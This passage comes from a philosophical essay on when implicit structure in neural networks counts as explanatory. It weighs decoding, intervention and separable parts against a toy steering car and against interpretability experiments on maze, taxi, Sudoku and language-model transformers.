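- **Intervention.** If we alter the vehicle so that it encodes something else, the system's behaviour changes to suit the new content, and the rest of its behaviour stays the same.
- **Separable working parts.** Each element of the structure has its own physical part, which does its own job and which we can change or remove without disturbing the others.

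Decoding alone shows very little about a mechanism. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin criticise neuroscientists who decode from brain recordings which landmarks a person is using to navigate, and then treat those landmarks as an explanation of the navigating. The recordings might correlate with a house or a palm tree without the brain using that correlation. If only the scientist reads the map, the explanation relies on the scientist's ability to read maps. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't include a cache of cake among its ingredients, even a small one. Guest and Martin also quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who complained in 1935 about the idea that rats have inner maps: "The charts do not control the movements of the ship". The autobot's card, by contrast, does control the autobot's movements.

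The four-unit network in which every unit helps encode both turns shows why the second standard requires care. Its output units compute the first turn from $0.6a + 0.8b$ and the second from $0.8a - 0.6b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activities of the top two units, and a result above 0.7 means left. For "right, right", $a$ is 0.84 and $b$ is 0.12, so both results are 0.6.

A crude intervention raises $a$ to 1.05 and leaves $b$ alone. The results are then 0.73 and 0.77, and the car turns left twice. This proves that the top-left unit affects the steering, but not that the network uses a code for the first turn in particular. A better intervention adds 0.12 to $a$ and 0.16 to $b$, which is how the codes for a left and a right first turn differ in those two units. The results are now 0.8 and 0.6, so the car turns left and then right. (The bottom two units would have to fall by 0.84 and 1.12 to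 complete the code for "left, right", but these output units don't read them.)

The content therefore predicted what the car would do, and the second turn stayed the same. The prediction could have failed, because the same change might have altered both turns or neither if the output units had used different weights.

When we intervene on a region of state space, we have to distinguish moving the network to another point from changing the layout of the points. In the maze-driving network, the state (−0.38, 0.92) normally comes third and produces the left turn. If we put the network into that state at the second step, the car turns left after 1 m instead of 2 m and follows the rest of its route from there. The last corridor comes out 1 m longer because the network still runs for eight steps. So the current state's position has the effect we would expect, but we haven't changed the layout of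 the points. To do that, we would have to change the weights.

The weights pass the second standard too easily. We decode the route from them by the same calculation that drives the car, so any change in the decoded route also changes the car's behaviour. A more informative test is whether we can change one element at a time. If we change the left output unit's weights from −0.38 and 0.92 to −0.92 and 0.38, it switches on at the fourth step instead of the third. The car turns left 1 m later and then immediately turns right, as it would if we moved the left notch 5 cm along the card. We can't make such precise changes with the four weights between the hidden units.

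The table applies the standards to these cases and to the sentence "Turn left, then right", as read by a driver.

| Vehicle | Decoding | Intervention | Separable working parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card | Yes, from the order and lengths of its stretches | Yes, a later notch gives a later turn | Yes, each notch steers the car separately |
| The written sentence | Yes, for anyone who knows English | Yes, swapping "left" and "right" swaps the turns | Yes, though the words have effects only through the driver |
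| A vector that superposes two turns | Yes, given the coding scheme | Yes, if the network reads it with suitable weights | No, every unit helps encode both turns |
| A region of state space | Yes, after recording many states | Only for the current state's position, since the region isn't a thing we can alter separately | No, the network is in only one of the states at a time |
| The weights of the maze-driving network | Yes, given the starting state | Yes, but partly because decoding repeats the calculation that drives the car | The output weights for each turn are, but the four hidden weights are not |

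Machamer and colleagues hold that entities act because of their properties. One of their examples is a signalling molecule, which binds to a receptor partly because of how electric charge is distributed over the whole molecule. The weighted sum $0.6a + 0.8b$ is likewise a joint property of two units, and it switches on the output unit. The units and connections are the working parts, and the encoded turn corresponds to one of their joint properties. Their account therefore doesn't support accepting the card and the sentence but rejecting the vector on the grounds that only separable parts can belong to a mechanism. Meeting the second standard is enough for implicit structure to belong in a mechanical explanation, provided that we also describe the parts that respond to it. The third standard marks a further difference, which matters when someone wants to repair or rearrange one element without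 touching the rest.

### One processor for many cases

The philosopher Martin Davies asked the related question of when a system knows a rule that isn't written down anywhere in it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains his answer and applies it to current language models. Davies required more than behaviour that fits the rule, because many different rules can fit the same behaviour. For example, a program that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be using their ears or their pupils.

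His main condition, *causal systematicity*, is that if several of a system's responses follow a common pattern, one component must be responsible for all of them. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It may have memorised each answer separately, or a single internal process may handle every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. We may not be able to tell which from its answers alone. But if we alter the single process, all the answers about the tower will change, whereas altering one memorised answer will change only that answer.

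The autobot satisfies this condition through its steering linkage, since the same pin and tie rods carry out every left turn. Crossing the linkage changes every left turn into a right turn, whereas moving a notch affects only the turns next to it. So even the card, with its explicit structure, depends on a tacit rule to steer the car.

Ramsey complained that no weight in a network is specific to a single command. Davies' condition makes this look less like a defect, because if a longer route had several left turns and the same output unit produced them all, that unit would be their common cause.

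The condition needs some tightening, though. A computer could store every sentence and its answer in a long list, and use one search routine to look them up. The routine is involved in every answer about the Eiffel Tower, so it seems to be a common cause, but the computer has only memorised a list. We can exclude this case by requiring that altering the component change the answers that follow the pattern but not the others. The search routine fails this requirement because breaking it would also spoil the answers about Berlin.

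Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations couldn't have tacit knowledge. He also required similar inputs to share a property that sends them to the same component. In a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so a component may have no shared pattern to respond to. Budding proposes a weaker requirement, that the network place inputs with similar meanings close together. Budding argues that language models meet it, and cites experiments in which editing one stored fact also changed the answers to reworded questions.

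Closeness by itself is weak evidence of a common process, since two nearby states can lie on opposite sides of a threshold. But Davies' original requirement may be easier to meet than he supposed. In the four-unit network, the states for "left, left" and "left, right" differ in every unit, so comparing them unit by unit reveals no shared pattern. Yet both give the output unit for the first turn the same weighted sum.

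### Content that pushes nothing

So far, structure has helped explain behaviour by affecting it. Dennett's story of the chess program and its queen suggests that structure might also help in another way. He thought the programmer's description was useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board. The program's tendency to bring its queen out early emerges from processes that do have what he calls "engineering reality".

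Cummins describes two ways this could happen. In one, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. It also rates moves by how aggressive they are, which suits the later stages of a game. Early on, few moves with the other pieces are aggressive enough, so the program keeps turning to the queen. In the other, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that getting the queen out is then really the *opponent's* goal.

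An opponent can use Dennett's description in both cases, but a programmer who wants to fix the fault needs to know which case it is. Rating aggressive moves less highly at the start might fix the first program and do nothing for the second. The description identifies and predicts a real pattern, but we can't learn from it which intervention would remove that pattern, so by the standards of mechanical explanation the pattern still needs to be explained.

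Ramsey's 1997 paper on networks considers a different reason for talking about content. Even if the content of a representation has no effects of its own, it might show us how a system is organised. If a program for restaurant bills stores a number under the label FOOD_PRICE, a programmer can use the label to find which steps work out the price of the food and which ones use it. When the tips come out wrong but the food price is right, the programmer knows to look at the later steps. But Ramsey denies that a trained network has separate stages that we could use content to identify.

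Elman's analysis is a partial reply. He knew that the network had to keep track of singular and plural, so he knew what to look for among its 70 hidden units. He used that content to find a direction in the space of states, although there was no separate stage. Only an intervention could show whether the network *uses* that direction.

Cummins would still find explanations like these incomplete. In his view, explaining behaviour by the rules a system executes is quite different from explaining it by what the system represents. Both are necessary, since a system without rules to execute couldn't act on anything it represented. The crossed linkage and the unit for left turns explain how a vehicle, once in place, produces a turn, but not why the sequence of turns suits this maze and not another.

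For that, Cummins needs a structure that we can compare with the maze. We can lay a ruler along the card's slit before the car moves and find that the first straight is 5 cm too short, which explains in advance why the car will hit a wall after 1 m. We can make the same prediction for the maze-driving network, but only by calculating its states one after another, as the network itself will do. The two turns of a superposed vector are an intermediate case. We can decode them without running the network's output units, but only if we know the coding scheme, and that scheme explains the car's behaviour only if the output units respond to the turns it assigns.

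## Experiments that alter implicit structure inside networks

Elman could tell singular from plural subjects by looking at his network's states, but he didn't change those states to see whether the predicted verbs changed too. Researchers have since altered the states of many trained networks, including some that solve mazes, to see whether their outputs change.

The usual tool for decoding is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as whether a wall is present, from activation states. A probe can succeed by using information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the four-unit network that stores two turns had only one output unit, which computes $0.6a + 0.8b$ and so responds to the first turn. A probe that computed $0.8a - 0.6b$ would always get the second turn right. But if someone changed the stored second turn from left to right by subtracting 0.16 from $a$ and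 adding 0.12 to $b$, the output unit's sum would stay the same, and so would the car's behavior.

### Opening a wall

The maze experiments use *transformers*, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a text as a series of *tokens*, such as words or punctuation marks. In each layer, it computes an activation state for each token, using the states of earlier tokens.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text listed the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest path. After training, the network had to produce the path itself. The researchers took its state at the last token before the path and trained a separate probe for each possible wall. Each probe computed a weighted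 sum of the numbers in the state and predicted a wall if the sum was above 0.5.

The best network found exactly the right path in 82% of 6 by 6 mazes with forks, and the probes predicted its walls with over 90% accuracy. Some of this accuracy is due to the outer walls, which are always present, but a single state still encoded most of the maze. The probes' accuracy and the network's performance improved most during the same periods of training, which the researchers called "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the encoded maze affects the path. A second network, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the goal about nine times out of ten, though often by going through walls. The probes could not decode a clear maze from this network.

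In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went on to change the encoded maze. They studied two transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. To see how the networks encoded connections, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation state by adding a few directions from a large stock. In Terry, each connection had its own direction, which was active at the semicolon after that connection in the text. Stan used two directions for each connection, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. The researchers think earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed because a probe's direction would also have disturbed the shared one.

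The researchers added a connection by setting its direction to the highest value they had seen, and removed one by setting its direction to zero. If the network used these directions, its path should go through the new opening or avoid the closed one. They tried this on 200 mazes for each connection. As a control, they replaced the network's states with the autoencoder's reconstructions without changing any connection. The paths stayed the same, so the replacement alone didn't cause the new paths.

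Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding worked 35% of the time and removing never worked, but the failures to remove are hard to interpret. Stan couldn't handle texts with more connections than its training texts had, so it already failed on the mazes that contained the extra connection. Surprisingly, it could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it directly to Stan's states. These results are good evidence that the encoded connections affect the path. They are weaker evidence that the encoded connections are the network's only record of the maze, because if they were, removing one should be as effective as adding one, as it is on the autobot's card, where cutting a notch adds a turn and filling it in removes the turn.

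### Moving a taxi without driving it

The closest successor to these studies concerns a real street plan. Vafa and colleagues had trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each described only by its origin, destination and turns. The most accurate network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the streets the researchers drew from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan's, and they concluded that the network had not learnt the map.

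Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and reached the opposite conclusion. By comparing the network's average states at different places, they found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could use its direction to decode with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there.

They then "teleported" the taxi by changing the position encoded in the network's state to an intersection next to the destination, without changing the written record of the ride. If the network uses the encoded position, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from there. This happened in at least one test ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Because one success per intersection is a lenient standard, the result shows that almost every direction can steer the taxi, but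 not how reliably.

In another test, the researchers put an intersection's direction into the state, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network never receives a map as input, so the information about which streets connect which intersections must be in its weights. As in the invented maze-driving network, we can see this information in how one state leads to the next.

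The state also encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers changed the encoded direction, the taxi followed the new one over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the encoded direction, the taxi still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations. This result meets a demanding part of the intervention standard, because the removal changed one aspect of the taxi's behaviour and preserved another.

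Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network satisfies two conditions from Shea: its states share the structure of the streets, and it exploits this structure. They base the second claim on the teleportation test, but the street test seems more relevant, because Shea's condition concerns relations among vehicles and teleportation changes only which vehicle is present. In the street test, the states for connected intersections produce one another, as happens in the rat's place cells.

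*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that an edit along a direction changes activation values, which are states of a physical processor, and that these states have the causal effects. This answers an objection that a follower of Fodor and McLaughlin might raise, that a direction in a space of states is a mathematical object and can't cause anything. The paper discusses a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers edited the network's state so that one of the opponent's pieces became the player's own, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

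### Swapping one word for another

The maze experiments change a position or a connection. Fodor and McLaughlin were more interested in constituents, and two studies used Smolensky's tensor products to test for them.

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to read up to six digits, compress them into a single state and then reproduce them. They did not build tensor products into these networks. They then trained a second network to approximate each state as a sum of digits bound to roles, and fed the approximations to the original decoder without retraining it.

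The result depended on the roles. When each role gave a digit's position counted from both ends of the sequence, the decoder reproduced over 99% of the sequences correctly. The figure was 87% when positions were counted only from the left, and 11% when they were counted only from the right. So although a theorist has to choose the roles, the network's behaviour can show that some choices are wrong. One of the network designs didn't fit any of the six role schemes. The method also didn't find much structure in four networks trained on ordinary sentences, whose states it could approximate fairly well while ignoring word order.

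Replacing a whole state doesn't show that each digit contributes separately to what the decoder does. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, tested for separate contributions by swapping single words. Their network turned commands from an invented language into actions, such as "jump opposite left", which means turning left twice and then jumping. It encoded each command as 100 numbers and got 98.5% of new commands right.

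None of the role schemes the researchers designed gave more than 44% accuracy, so they trained another network to find one. The scheme it found gave 94.8% accuracy with only 16 roles, many of which depended on position, such as the last word of the command before "after".

To swap a word, they took the state for "jump opposite left", subtracted the tensor product for "opposite" in its role, and added the one for "around" in the same role. If the decoder's output depends on the constituents, it should be the actions for "jump around left", which repeats a left turn and a jump. It was, and accuracy stayed high after several swaps in a row. This is the same kind of edit as adding 0.12 and 0.16 to two units of the four-unit network to turn a right into a left.

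This is strong evidence that implicit constituents can have effects, because the second network had learnt only to match the states, and the swaps could have failed. But the researchers exchanged only words of the same grammatical type, and never replaced "and" or "after", because those words change the roles of the others. Networks like this one also do badly on commands that differ more from their training examples. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complicated role scheme may be part of the reason.

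*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method to a large language model, GPT-OSS. It reports 31 kinds of edit on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and language. On average, the output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time. Some edits replaced one item with another, and others changed the structure. For instance, moving a letter from one list to another in a computer program worked 95% of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that language models' states are tensor products, and uses it to explain why several methods for interpreting them work. The edits to GPT-OSS make this hypothesis more plausible than it was when the only evidence came from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

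### Round the week or straight across it

Adding and subtracting directions treats the space of states as flat, but networks sometimes arrange related states along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the curve matters. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's average states for the seven possible answers formed a loop, in the order of the week.

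The researchers moved the model's state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the loop or in a straight line between the same end points. At each step, they recorded the probability the model gave each day. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, so it would be far from the state for any day.

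The most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the loop. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes wasn't a day at all. The average distance between the resulting probabilities and those the model normally produces was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the straight line. Months, letters and ages showed the same pattern, and overall the distance was about 2.8 times as large for the straight line.

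Part of this result is to be expected. The researchers fitted the loop to the average states for the seven days, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday passes close to the states for Tuesday and Wednesday, which should produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The reverse experiment is more informative. The researchers started from a smooth series of normal outputs and searched for states that would produce it. The states they found followed the loop more closely than the straight line did, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.42 for the line, where 1 is a perfect match. For ages, the scores were only 0.47 and 0.24.

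They also tested a layout that the model couldn't have learnt in training. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model a long series of words produced by wandering from square to square. The model's states came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Moving a state along the sheet in one direction changed only the row, and moving it in the other direction changed only the column.

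Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the states matters to behaviour. Their experiments do show that a state's position on the curve has orderly effects. But the experiments move one state at a time and leave the layout of the others unchanged, so they don't answer Simms' objection that a network never compares its present state with the states it might have been in. The geometry could describe how the model's later layers respond to states without those layers using it. The tasks are also simple, because the answer to each question is a point on the curve. The researchers say they haven't yet tried this with quantities that a network uses partway through a calculation.

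### When the mapping does the work

Each of these experiments needs a mapping from the network's states to something we understand, such as connections, words or days. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention can succeed because of the mapping rather than the network.

They examine *causal abstraction*, a formal version of the intervention standard. An algorithm describes a network in this sense if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network's state. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm records whether the first or second name is repeated, then gives the other name. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on two sentences, copies the part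 of the state that supposedly records which name is repeated from one run to the other, and checks whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

To find the right part of the state, researchers train an *alignment map*, which re-describes the state as a different list of numbers. They adjust the map until as many of these exchanges as possible succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function, under certain assumptions any algorithm that solves a task describes any network that solves it. The most important assumption is that each input produces a different state in every layer. The state then contains enough information to identify the input, so a flexible enough map can turn each exchange into a new state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the same exchange.

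If any map is allowed, a match is as easy to find as the one between the card and the dinner party. Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. With a flexible map, the name algorithm fit a language model almost perfectly throughout training, even at the start, when the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums. In the same experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively convincing but say they can't justify it formally. The way networks work partly justifies it, because a unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs and so could respond directly to anything a linear map picks out. A property that only an eight-layer map can find might take several more layers to detect, though the network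 may have those layers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the choice of maps with the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some pick out a "parasite", which links unrelated features of a network so that together they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

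Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. This suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding something the model uses for all names.

The best reply is to choose the mapping before looking at what the interventions do. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make interventions succeed, whereas Spies and colleagues trained their autoencoder only to rebuild states. Soulos and colleagues and Beckmann and colleagues also didn't train their maps to make interventions succeed. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly propose fitting a curve to the states that a network normally produces and allowing only interventions that follow it. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine these experiments in the way it undermines a search through every possible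 map.

An intervention can also put a network into a state that it would never normally reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such states can activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. Someone could turn the autobot's wheels by pushing the tie rods with a screwdriver, but this wouldn't show that the car normally steers that way. The maze study is open to this objection because Spies and colleagues switched on a new connection at every semicolon in the text at once, which no ordinary maze would do. Staying close to normal states helps, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether an intervention is misleading from how far the edited state is from normal ones. A large departure may be harmless if the later layers ignore it.

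### Whether the altered structure has parts

Even a successful intervention with a well-chosen map may not show whether a network has separate parts for the things it encodes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under interventions even if we don't know where in the network each variable is. A stricter definition, *constructive* abstraction, requires a separate group of the network's own variables for each variable in the algorithm. The autobot's card would meet this definition, but the four-unit network with superposed turns would not. We could describe its states with new axes so that each turn had its own numbers, but the units themselves would not change.

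The answer can also depend on which vehicle we choose. In Terry, the direction for a connection is normally active only at that connection's semicolon. If the vehicle is the whole series of states, it has a separate state for each connection, rather like a list of sentences. The single state that Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded is more like a superposed vector, because it encodes all the walls at once. GPT-OSS seems to be in between, because it has a state for every token, but to change one item the researchers edited the states of many other tokens too.

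Some networks have parts that a researcher might not expect. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on Sudoku. It encoded the board by rows, columns and boxes, which the puzzle's rules apply to, rather than cell by cell. Its last layer also had units that each detected when only one digit was still possible in a particular cell. These units are about as explicit as the notches in a card, but they represent a step in solving the puzzle rather than a piece of the board.

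The taxi network shows how a lack of separate parts can affect behaviour. Its directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, because most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. On long rides to distant destinations, the signal for the taxi's real position sometimes weakens, and the directions for other intersections interfere with it. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at one of those intersections but not where the taxi is. In a test of unusually long rides, 8.5% included an illegal move. In about a quarter of these failures, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, and removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 90%. So Vafa and colleagues' tangled map came largely from this interference, not from wrong information about the streets. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of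 the confusions are harmless. The autobot's card can't fail this way, because its notches don't overlap.
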